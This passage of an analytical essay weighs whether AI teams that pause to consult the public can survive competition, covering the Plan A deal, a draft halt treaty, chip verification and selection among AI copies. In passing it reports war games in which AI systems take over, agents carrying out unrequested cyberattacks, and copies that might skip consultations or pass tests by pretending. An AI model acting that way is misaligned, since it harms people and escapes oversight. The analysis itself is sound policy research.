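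Still, a team could make use of a slowdown already under way. If its rivals were holding back for a year while safety research caught up, the team could hold 24 half-month consultations in a row without losing any of its lead. Whether that was long enough would depend on the question. Safety researchers might finish while the public was still debating who should control the new systems or how to share the wealth from them. The rivals would then lose their reason to wait, and each further month of debate would reduce the team's lead.

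## Whether developers could agree to slow down and keep to it

An agreement could keep rivals waiting even after they no longer had their own reasons to wait. It would have to specify what it limits, whom it binds, how each party checks on the others, what happens to a party that cheats, and when it ends.

The most detailed proposal is Plan A, the deal at the center of *AI 2040*, which AI Futures Project published in July 2026. In the scenario, the United States and China make the deal in 2029, when AI is close to automating AI research.

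### What Plan A would limit

Plan A would ban intelligence explosions, in which AI systems take over AI research and each generation quickly builds a better one. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, described the timetable in the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Development would stop for about six months while the two countries set up inspections. It would then resume under a ceiling on AI capabilities, which both countries would raise at the same rate, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). In the mid-2030s, when AI systems are about as good as the best human experts, development would stop again until researchers learn to control smarter systems, and this pause could last indefinitely if they never do.

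Companies would also have to publish their research, including how they train their models. Customers' conversations would stay private, and companies wouldn't have to release the models themselves. A leader would then have few secrets, and dozens of companies could catch up with it.

The deal starts with two countries and later adds every other country with a major AI industry or an important role in chipmaking. Each government regulates its own companies, without a global regulator. It also watches what the others allow, and complains, bargains or threatens if something frightens it. Replying to a critic in *ai 2040 is it actually a deal*, one of the authors admitted that this was "relatively structureless" but thought it would still be a significant improvement.

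A team that relied on Plan A therefore couldn't know in advance how long its rivals would wait, because that would depend on negotiations between governments, which might last for years.

### Finding the chips

The plan assumes that the United States and China don't trust each other. They can still check on each other because training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips, which only a few companies can make. Auditors from both countries would watch the chip factories and use customer records to trace chips already sold. The governments would then move almost all the chips into data centers that both sides monitor. Astral Codex Ten, whose author contributed some writing to the plan, reports an estimate that this would find 98.5 percent of existing chips.

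A government that wanted to cheat could build a secret project with the other 1.5 percent. AI Futures Project estimates that it would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive strategic advantage. That estimate can be roughly checked with the equation Tadepalli used for Anthropic's research. With 1.5 percent of the open projects' computing power and the same amount of labor, a secret project would move at about 15 percent of their full speed. But if most of its researchers were AI systems, it would need chips to run them too, and its speed might fall as low as 1.5 percent. Progress that took the open projects a year at full speed would take the secret one between seven and 67 years.

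*Additional research for plan a* says that many of its authors had different intuitions about secret projects and that they are still substantially uncertain. A secret project could use every algorithm the open projects published, so it wouldn't have to make all of that progress itself. Partly for this reason, Kokotajlo would limit the speed of the open projects, while keeping them fast enough to stay ahead of secret ones.

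Kokotajlo also argues that anyone who fears a small hidden project should fear the present race even more. If 1 percent of the world's chips could produce superintelligence in two years, the leading companies could probably do it in a few months. This is a good reason to want an agreement, but it doesn't make a hidden project easier to find.

Checking large data centers would be fairly cheap. Kokotajlo expects the first monitoring hardware to cost less than $10 billion, and after that each new data center would cost about 0.1 to 1 percent more. Some of the hardware still has to be developed. Until then, inspectors could visit data centers to confirm that the chips were off, but those chips couldn't serve customers either. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from Oxford, concludes that research done now would make later agreements cheaper to check.

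Smuggled chips are a harder problem. If smugglers have hidden chips from the Chinese government, the government couldn't account for them even if it wanted to, and Washington would probably assume it was lying. Kokotajlo thinks the United States should either enforce its export controls properly or repeal them.

### The threat to destroy data centers

A country could also break the deal openly, using the chips in its monitored data centers. Under Plan A it would have many chips, because both countries keep building data centers while the deal lasts.

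In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Davidson uses AI Futures Project's own figures to work out how dangerous this would be. Computing power would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, and each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year without the deal would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

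Two weeks is about as long as one consultation takes in the earlier examples. If a rival broke the deal just as a team asked the public a question, the race might be over before the team had its answer.

Plan A tries to prevent this by letting each side disable or destroy the other's new data centers. American chips would stop working unless China kept sending them a code, and Chinese chips would need one from the United States. The two countries would also build their new data centers abroad, for example American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, so that a rival could seize or destroy them without attacking the owner's territory. If the deal collapsed, each side would be back to roughly the computing power it had before.

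Davidson doubts that a government would carry out this threat. Nuclear deterrence works because a country that attacks first expects to suffer the same in return. Under Plan A, the country punishing a cheat would be the one attacking first, so it would expect to lose its own data centers. To keep the cheat from rebuilding quickly, it would also have to destroy the cheat's robots and chip factories, which by then might make up most of the physical economy.

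China would have another reason to hesitate. In the scenario, it has a little more than half as much computing power as the United States in 2040, but it would have only a tenth as much if both sides lost what they had built under the deal.

Kokotajlo agrees that the cost would be huge and thinks it should be, because governments might otherwise use the threat in trade disputes. He argues that if the other countries would rather let a cheat continue than wreck their own economies, they probably don't think the danger is very great. But even a badly frightened government might take several days to decide. By then, an explosion in 2033 would be well under way, and one in 2040 would be over.

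Davidson suggests, among other measures, having AI systems bomb the data centers of anyone who breaks the deal, without waiting for human approval. The public would then have no say in what might be the most important decision under the agreement.

Davidson leans toward a different limit, which would stop countries from building more chips and let software improve slowly. A country that broke the deal would first have to build extra data centers, which takes time. Kokotajlo called this a very reasonable alternative, but pointed out that an algorithm, unlike a data center, can't be destroyed once it has been invented.

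### How the deal could end early

According to Plan A, the plan would most likely fail because regulators mistakenly approved a dangerous system. This could happen at any time but is most likely in the early years, before regulators have much experience.

The next most likely failure is that the deal breaks down. A war over Taiwan could end the inspections even if it had nothing to do with AI. Arms control agreements have a mixed record of lasting. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but Russia suspended its participation in the last one in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. The United States left the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, little more than two years after it took effect.

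AI Futures Project has run about ten war games in which the players start with a rough commitment to something like Plan A. In one, the players limited computing power but didn't make research public. They made little progress on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), and after a few years a new administration dropped the limits. The country raced to superintelligence, and the AI systems took over. Kokotajlo thinks something like this happened in about two of the games.

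Cheating might become easier or harder as technology improved. Astral Codex Ten warns that if researchers eventually learn to train a dangerous AI on a university department's computers, no government could be sure that others weren't doing it. Plan A raises the hope that AI will make human lie detection reliable, so that leaders could prove they weren't cheating. But *plan a by ai 2040*, a review of the scenario, points out that AI would help little with enforcement at the start, when the deal would need it.

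### A halt that could last decades

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted a stricter agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026). It would stop general AI systems from becoming more capable before they could automate AI research, and the halt might last for decades.

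| | Plan A | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| What it limits | How capable AI may be, under a ceiling that rises | The size of training runs, and research toward superintelligence |
| Whom it binds | The United States and China, then others | A coalition led by the United States and China |
| How countries check | Monitored data centers and public research | Monitored chips, inspections, and interviews with researchers |
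| What a cheat faces | The loss of its new data centers | Sanctions, then stronger action to stop its project |
| When it ends | When researchers can control superintelligence, which is around 2040 in the scenario | When alignment methods have worked for years and other dangers are under control |

The treaty would ban training runs of more than $10^{24}$ operations. That limit is strict, since DeepSeek's R1 took about four times as many. Runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ operations would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips would have to keep them in a monitored facility. At 40 percent of peak speed, 16 H100s would take about five years to do $10^{24}$ operations.

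These limits would become less effective if algorithms kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes $10^{26}$ operations to train today would take $10^{24}$ in a little over four years. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than $10^{26}$, so a country could match them without exceeding the training limit.

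The treaty therefore restricts research too. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, so governments could monitor them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and doing so would be much more intrusive than counting chips.

A longer halt also has to survive more changes of government. Plan A, quoted by hardlyworking1 in *Executive summary*, says that even a well-run shutdown would "plausibly collapse within a decade or so" and lead to another dangerous race. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty might not last as long as needed. They think a five-year pause might reduce the danger substantially but might not be enough.

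Even a much shorter agreement would leave plenty of time for consultation. Scher and colleagues think the United States could pause alone for about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If China paused too but nobody enforced the deal elsewhere, it would probably take a couple of years for someone else to catch up. With one month in reserve and half a month per consultation, the budget formula allows 10 full waits in the first case and 46 in the second.

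### What companies and governments have done

Most of the public steps taken in 2026 would make a speed limit easier to introduce later, but they didn't set one.

In late July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. According to AI Futures Project, it asked the American government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing AI development. It didn't limit anyone's speed or bind the companies whose employees signed it.

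A week later, AI Futures Project suggested several limits that the United States could place on its own companies. One would require a company to spend at least 70 percent of its computing power on serving customers and at least 25 percent on safety work that it made public. That would leave at most 5 percent for everything else, including private work on capabilities. In Gan's model, labs spent 7.7 percent on capabilities under a common rule that allowed up to a year's delay.

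Another proposal would let companies automate AI research only with models that had finished training at least nine months earlier. The most ambitious proposal would cap the risk of existential catastrophe, perhaps at 1 percent per month. Over 18 months that comes to about 17 percent, compared with 75 percent for Gan's three racing labs. But assessors would have to judge how dangerous each company was, and AI Futures Project warns that these judgments would be subjective enough for a bad government to abuse.

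*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) also called for a slower pace, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, in an incident involving the company Hugging Face. Amodei wanted outside evaluators inside every leading company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and then coordination with governments such as China's. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. This is a voluntary promise that binds only Anthropic, but evaluators could later check whether a company was obeying a limit on its pace of development.

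The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on September 29. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that it "advocated similar steps across the industry," meaning steps like Anthropic's decision to let evaluators in. By that description, the Accord makes a later limit easier to enforce, but it does not slow companies down or force them to accept evaluators.

Amodei's second essay, published in November, went further and called for laws to pace AI development, including "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement." Anthropic had taken some first steps toward following these principles voluntarily and hoped to formalize them. Amodei still thought that stopping or pausing AI development was neither feasible nor desirable, so he was proposing slower progress rather than a halt like the one in the draft treaty.

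Congress could set binding limits. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) described three major proposals that would let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by December 4. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also require approval before a company released an advanced model, which could delay releases without slowing the research behind them. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to a speed limit because it would let the government restrict how fast capabilities grow. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, as long as the whole full-speed period in Gan's model.

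In September, during a Chinese state visit, the White House began setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could help the two governments understand an accident before they blamed each other, but it would not limit what either may build.

Britain wants an international agreement called the Manchester Compact. The Prime Minister's Office announced on November 30 that the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. It does not bind any country yet, and that list does not include a limit on the speed of AI development, although independent checks would help enforce one.

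### Competition law and companies already in the lead

Companies can't easily agree on limits among themselves. Amodei wrote that some useful kinds of coordination would be "legally challenging" and would need government support. American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to produce less or hold back new products. In 1969, the Justice Department sued the largest American carmakers for conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled. AI companies could argue that a delay protected the public, but they would be taking a legal risk.

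The government could avoid the problem by imposing the same limit on every company, since the companies wouldn't have to agree. Congress could also exempt safety agreements from antitrust law. Either way, a leading team that wanted its American rivals to slow down would probably need the government's help.

Limits could also protect the companies that are already ahead. The rule that companies use 70 percent of their computing power to serve customers would need an exception for small firms, because a new company with no customers couldn't comply. The draft treaty would similarly let people keep using existing models while banning new ones of the same size, so companies that had already trained large models would face no new competition.

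Plan A deals with this better. It was meant to avoid a monopoly, and public research would let newcomers copy the leaders' methods. Newcomers would still have to buy chips, but they would have years to catch up.

### What each country would give up

Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that verification can't settle which country should be ahead. Plan A would attract China by giving it access to American algorithms and time to catch up, but Washington would probably reject a deal for those reasons. If the deal instead preserved a large American lead, Beijing would see it as a way of holding China back.

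Kokotajlo replies that the United States would keep its lead in computing power, and that China is probably getting most of the algorithms already. He thinks China currently expects to win in the long run and so has little reason to sign. It might change its mind if it came to fear losing control of AI or realized it wasn't going to catch up.

Kokotajlo guesses that the United States is the less likely of the two to want a deal, because a country in the lead tends to think things are going well. In the model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, by contrast, the frontrunner was much easier to persuade to pause, but it knows the odds of a catastrophe and keeps most of its advantage during a pause. Plan A would ask the United States to give away its algorithms, so Kokotajlo's guess seems more realistic for this deal.

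Kokotajlo now wishes the scenario had started with American regulation. The United States could slow its own companies first and then ask China to do the same. Going first would show that the United States was serious, and it would also slow the Chinese companies that copy American ones.

Countries that stayed out of a deal would gain ground on those that joined. Scher and colleagues expect that the United States and China could persuade nearly every other country to join, and could use export controls and sanctions against the rest. This is plausible while only a few companies can make advanced chips, but it would become harder if algorithms improved so much that a country needed only a few chips.

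### How likely an agreement is

Plan A puts the chance that it or something like it will happen at 5 to 20 percent, according to 80,000 Hours. This estimate seems to be a judgment, not a calculation. Kokotajlo said that a major deal with China, a serious slowdown by companies and fully public research all seemed unlikely, with public research probably the least likely.

His main reason for hope is that politics can change quickly. The United States and the Soviet Union were nearly enemies until Germany invaded the Soviet Union, and then they fought on the same side. More recently, the Trump administration went from opposing all AI regulation to stopping the deployment of a Claude model.

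War games provide a little more evidence. AI Futures Project has run about 100, most of them starting a few months before AI automates AI research. In a fair number of them, although not most, the United States and China agreed to shut down AI, but usually too late, after a superintelligent AI had gone rogue. The players aren't real leaders and the organizers have strong views about AI, so the games are better evidence that people can imagine such an agreement than of how likely it is.

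Friedman reports a slightly lower range, with individual authors putting the chance of Plan A at 3 to 15 percent. He also cites a 48 percent chance that the deal would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. If that risk applies to the 5 to 20 percent range, the chance that countries make such a deal and keep it working for ten years is about 3 to 10 percent.

A team that needed less time could be more confident. If the 48 percent risk were spread evenly over the ten years, the chance of serious trouble would be about 6 percent in any one year and about 0.3 percent during a half-month consultation. The larger difficulty is reaching an agreement at all.

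People who want a stricter agreement don't expect one soon. Scher and colleagues wrote that the political will for their treaty didn't yet exist, and suggested starting with transparency and building up to a halt in stages. A modest agreement on evaluators or incident reports is surely more likely than Plan A. But rivals could sign it and keep racing, so it wouldn't remove the premise that a team's rivals won't wait.

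### A slower pace without a public say

Amodei argued that pacing would give society more time for "the necessary public deliberations" about AI. It would, but an agreement on speed doesn't require anyone to hold those deliberations or act on the results.

Under Plan A, governments and their regulators decide when to raise the ceiling. People could read the published research and complain, which is more than they can do now, but governments wouldn't have to wait for their response before raising it. People outside the United States and China would have even less influence, because their governments would be what Astral Codex Ten calls "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers."

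The draft treaty similarly leaves out the public. It mentions a late 2025 statement, signed by tens of thousands of people, that called for a ban on superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and a scientific consensus that it would be safe. The treaty's own suggested conditions for ending the halt include a consensus about alignment methods but not public approval.

A limit on capabilities wouldn't necessarily slow AI systems' thinking. Kokotajlo imagines a billion AI researchers working on alignment at 100 times human speed during a long pause. During a one-month consultation, a rival that obeyed the agreement couldn't exceed the limit, but each of these researchers would still lose the equivalent of more than eight years of work at human speed by waiting.

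Governments could write consultation into an agreement, for example by requiring a public vote in each country before the ceiling rose. But voters in China and the United States could then hold back the other country's companies, and neither government has an obvious reason to accept that.

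## When selection has too little time to act

If rivals refuse to slow down and no agreement makes them, a team that consults the public will fall behind teams that don't. But the selection version of the race argument also requires the non-consulting teams to end up with most of the world's resources, which takes time.

Faster teams may not have time to displace the teams that consult. The transition window is the period between the arrival of accelerated teams and a settled order in which competition no longer decides who holds power. If it closes early, the teams that consult might still hold a large share of power.

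Selection works only if teams differ in their habits, those habits last, and one of them is linked to faster growth. If every team consults, there is nothing to select. If teams keep changing their policies, a month of fast growth doesn't spread the policy behind it. When all three conditions hold, the outcome depends on how large the growth advantage is and how long it lasts.

### How fast non-consulting teams would spread

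Let non-consulting teams hold resources $N$, which grow at a rate $g_N$ per month, and let consulting teams hold $C$, which grow at $g_C$. The ratio $N/C$ then grows at the difference between the two rates, $a = g_N - g_C$. If $p$ is the non-consulting share of all resources, $N/C$ is equal to $p/(1-p)$. After $t$ months, therefore,

$$\ln\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + a\,t$$

Biologists use the same equation for a fitter strain of bacteria taking over a culture. If non-consulting teams start with 10 percent of the resources, it gives these results:

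| Monthly growth advantage | Share after 18 months | Time to reach 50 percent | Time to reach 90 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12% | 220 months | 439 months |
| 5% | 21% | 44 months | 88 months |
| 20% | 80% | 11 months | 22 months |
| 50% | 99.9% | 4 months | 9 months |

The full-speed period in Gan's model lasts eighteen months. Non-consulting teams would have about a fifth of the resources by the end of it if their advantage were 5 percent, and nearly all of them well before then if it were 50 percent.

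A small starting share of accelerated teams doesn't help much. Starting from 1 percent instead of 10 percent adds 48 months when their advantage is 5 percent, but only about five months when it is 50 percent.

### Counting doublings instead of months

The size of the advantage depends on how fast everyone is growing. Suppose a team's resources double every year while it works and stop growing while it waits for the public. If it spends a tenth of its time waiting, it grows about 0.6 percentage points a month more slowly than a team that never waits. With that difference, teams that never wait would need 63 years to go from a 10 percent share to a 90 percent share. If resources doubled every two weeks, they would need less than two and a half years. Both cases take about 63 doublings, so even a short period may be long enough for selection if growth is fast.

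The number of emulations might double very quickly, because a copy starts as an adult with all of the original's skills and nobody has to raise or train it. Bostrom pointed out that a government that guaranteed every upload a minimum income and let uploads copy themselves freely would soon go bankrupt, however fast its economy grew. Shulman cited models in which emulations double the size of the economy every few weeks or less. With a doubling every two weeks, an 18-month window would contain 39 doublings, and the share of teams that never waited would rise from 10 to 62 percent.

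Selection could be harsher still if emulations had to pay for their hardware out of wages. In Shulman's account, companies keep making copies until wages fall to the cost of the hardware they run on. A group with even a modest productivity advantage can then outbid the others for hardware, and those that depend on wages can no longer afford to exist. A team that spent a tenth of its time waiting might be priced out. A leading team that owned its data centers wouldn't face that problem because it wouldn't pay rent.

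Copying an emulation's file is quick, but every copy needs chips, and running one at human speed could take 10,000 H100-equivalents or more. If computing power doubled every six months, as it does in Gan's model, it would double only three times in an 18-month window. Even if the consulting teams didn't grow, the non-consulting share would rise from 10 percent to just 47 percent. This estimate counts only growth in the supply of chips, but teams can also grow by improving their software or by buying or seizing each other's hardware.

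### Why Bostrom thought only a singleton could stop it

Bostrom considered two ways to protect traits that are a competitive disadvantage, the first of which is to prevent fitter variants from arising. Uploads could check that every copy was identical to the original, which would rule out accidental mutations. But individuals also change as they learn, and combining parts of different minds could have unforeseen effects. Preventing all of this might require a completely static society. Prevention would also come too late, because some people who would upload themselves would already be happy to give up leisure and make as many copies as they could. Bostrom called this approach a non-starter, except as a minor aid.

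It looks even less promising for consultation, because a team can stop consulting people whenever it likes, whereas a mind can't easily stop being conscious, one of the traits Bostrom wanted to protect.

The alternative is to change what competition rewards. Bostrom suggested taxing the types that would otherwise take over and subsidizing the ones worth keeping. In the formula, a tax on non-consulting teams would lower their advantage, $a$. If the tax halved $a$, they would take twice as long to spread, and if it reduced $a$ to zero, they wouldn't spread.

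Bostrom doubted that a free market would do this by itself. Everyone might want the valuable types to survive, but each person's contribution would make almost no difference, so each would spend the money on something else. Consultation has the same problem if the whole world benefits from it and only the team that waits bears the burden.

Bostrom thought a singleton was needed because, in the long run, countries without the tax would outgrow any country that imposed it alone. If resources doubled every year and the tax slowed a country's growth by a tenth, its rivals would need decades to leave it far behind. A country that expected the window to close within ten years could therefore protect consultation for the whole period without controlling the world. It couldn't do so if resources doubled every two weeks, because its rivals would be far ahead long before the ten years were up.

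### Superorganisms

Shulman called the self-sacrificing groups of emulations that competition would favor "superorganisms." Such a group could save a worker at its most alert, run a fresh copy for each short task, and delete that copy when the task was done. Shulman thought this might make emulations several times as productive at work that takes less than an hour. Most people would object to being deleted every hour, so a group whose members didn't mind would have a large advantage.

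Some people may already be suited to this. Shulman cited a survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned toward the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies.

A group could also use saved copies to keep its values from changing. It could test one copy thoroughly, make all the others from it, and replace each worker with a fresh copy before the worker's views had time to drift. Workers with the same values could cooperate without contracts or courts.

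Superorganisms would be dangerous opponents because they could tolerate enormous losses. Shulman imagined a country that could destroy its enemy with a surprise attack but would lose 90 percent of its own inhabitants. Ordinary people would regard that as a disaster, but a superorganism could replace its losses with new copies, so its members would see them as no worse than a normal day's deletions.

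But superorganisms might also be better at ending the competition. Two superorganisms that distrusted each other could send inspection teams made up of copies from both sides into each other's territory. Regularly resetting the inspectors to a saved state would keep them from taking home secrets useful in an attack. Shulman thought that enough of these arrangements could create a singleton. That would reduce the danger of endless competition but increase the danger of a singleton with terrible values.

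Robin Hanson was unconvinced in his reply on the blog Overcoming Bias, *Shulman On Superorgs*. He pointed out that evolution and human organizations both achieve much more shared loyalty on small scales than on large ones. The cells of one brain work together better than the members of a species do, and a firm is more united than a nation. When parts of a large system adapt to different circumstances, their values may drift apart, and finding and correcting every difference could take a lot of resources.

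Keeping everyone close to a single template can also make a team less skilled. Copies that specialize in different jobs learn different things, and there may be no easy way to merge that learning into one mind. The copy that is best on average might be worse at each job than the copy that specializes in it. Hanson thought that emulations could get most of the benefits more cheaply through property rights, contracts and trade. Before being copied, an emulation could even agree that the copy's life would end when the copy could no longer earn enough to support itself.

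I expect the answer depends on how well copies can share what they learn, and neither Shulman nor Hanson had evidence about that. AI companies already run many copies of the same trained model, and those copies start with the same dispositions. This fits Shulman's view, but it also fits Hanson's, since he accepted that copies of one highly trained worker would coordinate a bit better but saw no reason for this to extend to a whole civilization.

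If Shulman is right, a few large groups might end the contest between them fairly soon. Selection would have more time and more variety to act on if Hanson is right, because many organizations would go on trading and competing.

### Selection inside one organization

A team without rivals could still lose the habit of consulting because of how it chose its own members. Shulman described how a superorganism might improve its workers by training thousands or millions of copies in different ways, testing them, using the best performers as templates for the next generation, and deleting the rest. If the test measured how much work a copy finished in a month, copies that preferred to skip consultations would probably score well.

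Suppose 1 percent of the copies have that preference, and that it makes them twice as likely to become templates. With one round of selection a week, they would be a majority after seven weeks and 91 percent of the copies after ten. Resetting workers to a saved state stops each worker from changing, but it wouldn't prevent this shift, because the organization can still choose to save a different worker next time.

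An organization can prevent it by changing the test so that it could reject any copy that skipped a consultation, however much work the copy finished. If the organization had no rivals, it wouldn't fall behind anyone by doing this. But its managers would need to know that the problem existed, and they would need a test that copies couldn't pass by pretending.

Bostrom saw a similar problem for singletons. A world order with no external competitors would still have to regulate its own population, perhaps by taxing different types of agent at different rates and banning the creation of the most dangerous ones. Otherwise, an internal faction could grow until it overthrew the constitution.

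### When everything happens faster

A window could be short because everyone is growing very fast. Consultation would then be harder to sustain, because ordinary people would still need as long to answer as before.

Suppose non-consulting teams double their resources ten times during the transition, while consulting teams grow at the same rate but stop for half a month at each doubling. If the transition takes ten years, consulting teams complete 9.6 doublings, and the non-consulting teams' share of resources rises from 10 to 13 percent. If it takes five months, consulting teams complete only five doublings, and the non-consulting teams' share rises from 10 to 78 percent.

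Teams could respond by consulting less often. If they consulted once in those five months instead of at each doubling, the non-consulting share would rise only to 18 percent. A short window can therefore protect a team that consults on one or two very important decisions, but it gives little protection to a team that wants to consult at every stage.

It also doesn't stop a single rival from overtaking the team, and it may make being overtaken matter more. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave ten years of progress in six months as an example of what a rapid feedback loop in AI research might look like. At that pace, a half-month consultation would set a team back by ten months of progress at the old rate. A rival one month ahead would have technology that once would have taken 20 months to develop.

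The rival wouldn't necessarily catch up sooner, because a gap in months can stay the same while everyone speeds up, as Kokotajlo illustrated with two cars. But a rival that did get ahead could do much more with a small lead, so premise 4 of the race argument, that an overtaken team loses its influence, becomes more plausible.

Theft is also more dangerous. In another interview with Patel (2026, *Paul Christiano*), Paul Christiano argued that companies should pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research. Otherwise, China could steal a superintelligence while it was still improving rapidly, and the companies would then be unable to slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong.

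### What closes the window

Most forecasts estimate when AI will reach some level of ability, but reaching it doesn't end the competition. If two hostile countries both had superintelligence, they could go on competing for years.

The outcome could also be settled before anyone noticed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, distinguishes the point of no return, when human decisions can no longer change the outcome, from both the arrival of an AI system with particular abilities and a visible takeover. A public consultation held after the point of no return would be useless, even if the government and the companies were still in place.

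A small group might end the competition early by taking power. AI Futures Project doesn't expect the winner of an AI race to have much of a lead. But the project warns that if the winner's systems did obey the winner, a tiny group or even one person could control the world's only superintelligences "for some months." Some of the options those systems offered would amount to taking over the world. If the group turned all of those down, its rivals would presumably catch up and the competition would continue.

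A coalition could also shorten the time selection has to act. Bostrom speculated that advanced minds might be able to commit themselves permanently to an alliance, perhaps by letting others scan their minds and control their motivations. If a war for resources broke out, each side would bargain for the support of uncommitted agents. Some of the less competitive agents might get good terms from the winning side, and their allies could never break the deal.

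A team that valued consultation could use the same approach by demanding a permanent public vote on certain questions as a condition of joining. It would have to do this early, while the others still needed its help.

### Whether early values would last

Once competition ended, whoever held power might be able to preserve the same values for a very long time. Shulman described a government that copied one saved state billions of times to staff its army, police and bureaucracy. It would replace each copy with a fresh one after a short time at work, so the staff would never change their minds. Such a government could enforce a liberal democratic constitution or create "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism."

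A singleton wouldn't have to do this. Bostrom thought it could allow experiments and step in later if one of them threatened its constitution. He also doubted that values would last by default. A population would keep its values only if its members never died or changed their minds, if they passed their values on undiluted, or if as many people adopted those values as abandoned them. Hanson's doubts about detecting drift apply here too. So an end to competition makes it possible to fix values permanently, but someone would still have to choose to do it and have the means.

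The less time selection has, the more the settled order will resemble the teams that entered the transition. A short period of selection therefore helps consultation only if it was already common. If non-consulting teams started with 90 percent of the resources instead of 10, a 5 percent monthly advantage would give them 96 percent after 18 months, and without any selection they would still have 90 percent.

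Shulman therefore suggested choosing, testing and training the earliest emulations carefully, so that any superorganisms or singleton they later formed would have values closer to human ones.

### How long the window might last

Forecasters have mostly estimated the length of the "takeoff," the time AI takes to go from automating research work to superintelligence. The takeoff's length is probably the best available guide to how long the window will last, although the window could be shorter or longer.

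The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) starts the takeoff when AI can do all of a leading project's coding. It ends when AI is far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, gave a 30 percent chance that the takeoff would take less than a year and a 60 percent chance that it would take less than three years. With his parameters, the model's figures were 26 and 43 percent. He raised them mainly because the model left out the possibility that AI would also speed up chip design, chip production and the wider economy.

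A very fast takeoff in this model usually depends on "research taste," the skill of choosing which experiments to run and learning from them. As AI gets better at this, each experiment produces more progress, but good ideas become harder to find. If taste improves fast enough to make up for the scarcer ideas, each doubling of ability takes less time than the one before, and the takeoff can last only months. If it doesn't, progress may stall until the project gets more chips.

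An August 2026 revision, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), made very short takeoffs less likely. The earlier version had ignored the time developers need to train a new model before they can benefit from a better algorithm. Brendan Halstead also allowed a 25 percent chance that hidden bottlenecks would keep the takeoff from taking less than six months. At the other end, he thought that automated hardware research would make a takeoff of more than five years quite unlikely. (His endpoint was slightly lower, an AI that at least matched top experts at virtually everything.)

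| Forecast or scenario | Time to superintelligence |
|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, from full coding automation | Within a year |
| *AI 2027* at 65 percent of its pace (Lifland and Kokotajlo) | About a year and a half |
| Lifland's odds, December 2025 | 30% under one year, 60% under three |
| *AI 2040* without its deal, from 2029 | About a year |
| *AI 2040* with its deal, from 2029 | About 11 years |

The slower version of *AI 2027* is based on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), which found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. That rate would stretch the takeoff from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised the figure to about 75 percent. The last two rows show how much an agreement could matter. The deal in the AI Futures Project's scenario slows the race but also gives selection another decade to act.

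AI forecasters' timelines became much shorter in November 2026, after METR estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted that AI would probably be able to replace a company's entire human research staff in 2027. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would follow before 2028. On some of their forecasts, the gap between these two milestones could easily be less than a year. They also reported that a simple model by Tom Davidson predicts superintelligence in about a year, if AI can keep accelerating its own progress through software alone.

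Christiano put the chance of a superintelligence that could overthrow the government within a year at one in three if nobody slowed down. Mowshowitz thought AI able to take over AI research was somewhat less than 50 percent likely to arrive in 2027, and worried that some people were overreacting to METR's report.

These forecasts change a lot. The December 2025 model predicted full coding automation three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* did. By November 2026, the same group expected an even more capable system in 2027. It had also inferred a speedup from METR's report that had less than a 4 percent chance under its most aggressive forecast three months earlier.

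Erdil expects a much slower transition. He told Patel there was a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI would set off a rapid, software-driven feedback loop in the next three years, while Kokotajlo put the chance above 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. The length of the window also depends on when accelerated teams arrive. If they arrived years before full automation, it could last a decade or more.

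With a 5 percent monthly advantage, non-consulting teams that started with 10 percent of the resources would hold 17 percent after one year and 40 percent after three. If Lifland's odds are right, superintelligence has a 60 percent chance of arriving before their share rises above that. With a 50 percent advantage, they would hold 98 percent after one year, and would fall short of a majority only if takeoff lasted about four months or less.

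After ten years, even the 5 percent advantage would give non-consulting teams a 98 percent share. But an advantage that large is unlikely in a slow transition. If resources doubled only once a year, teams' total growth would be about 6 percent a month, and consulting teams would have to stop growing almost completely to fall behind by 5 points. If consulting teams lost a tenth of their growth instead, the non-consulting share would reach only 18 percent after a decade. Consultation could therefore survive a long transition more easily than a short one, if growth was slow enough.

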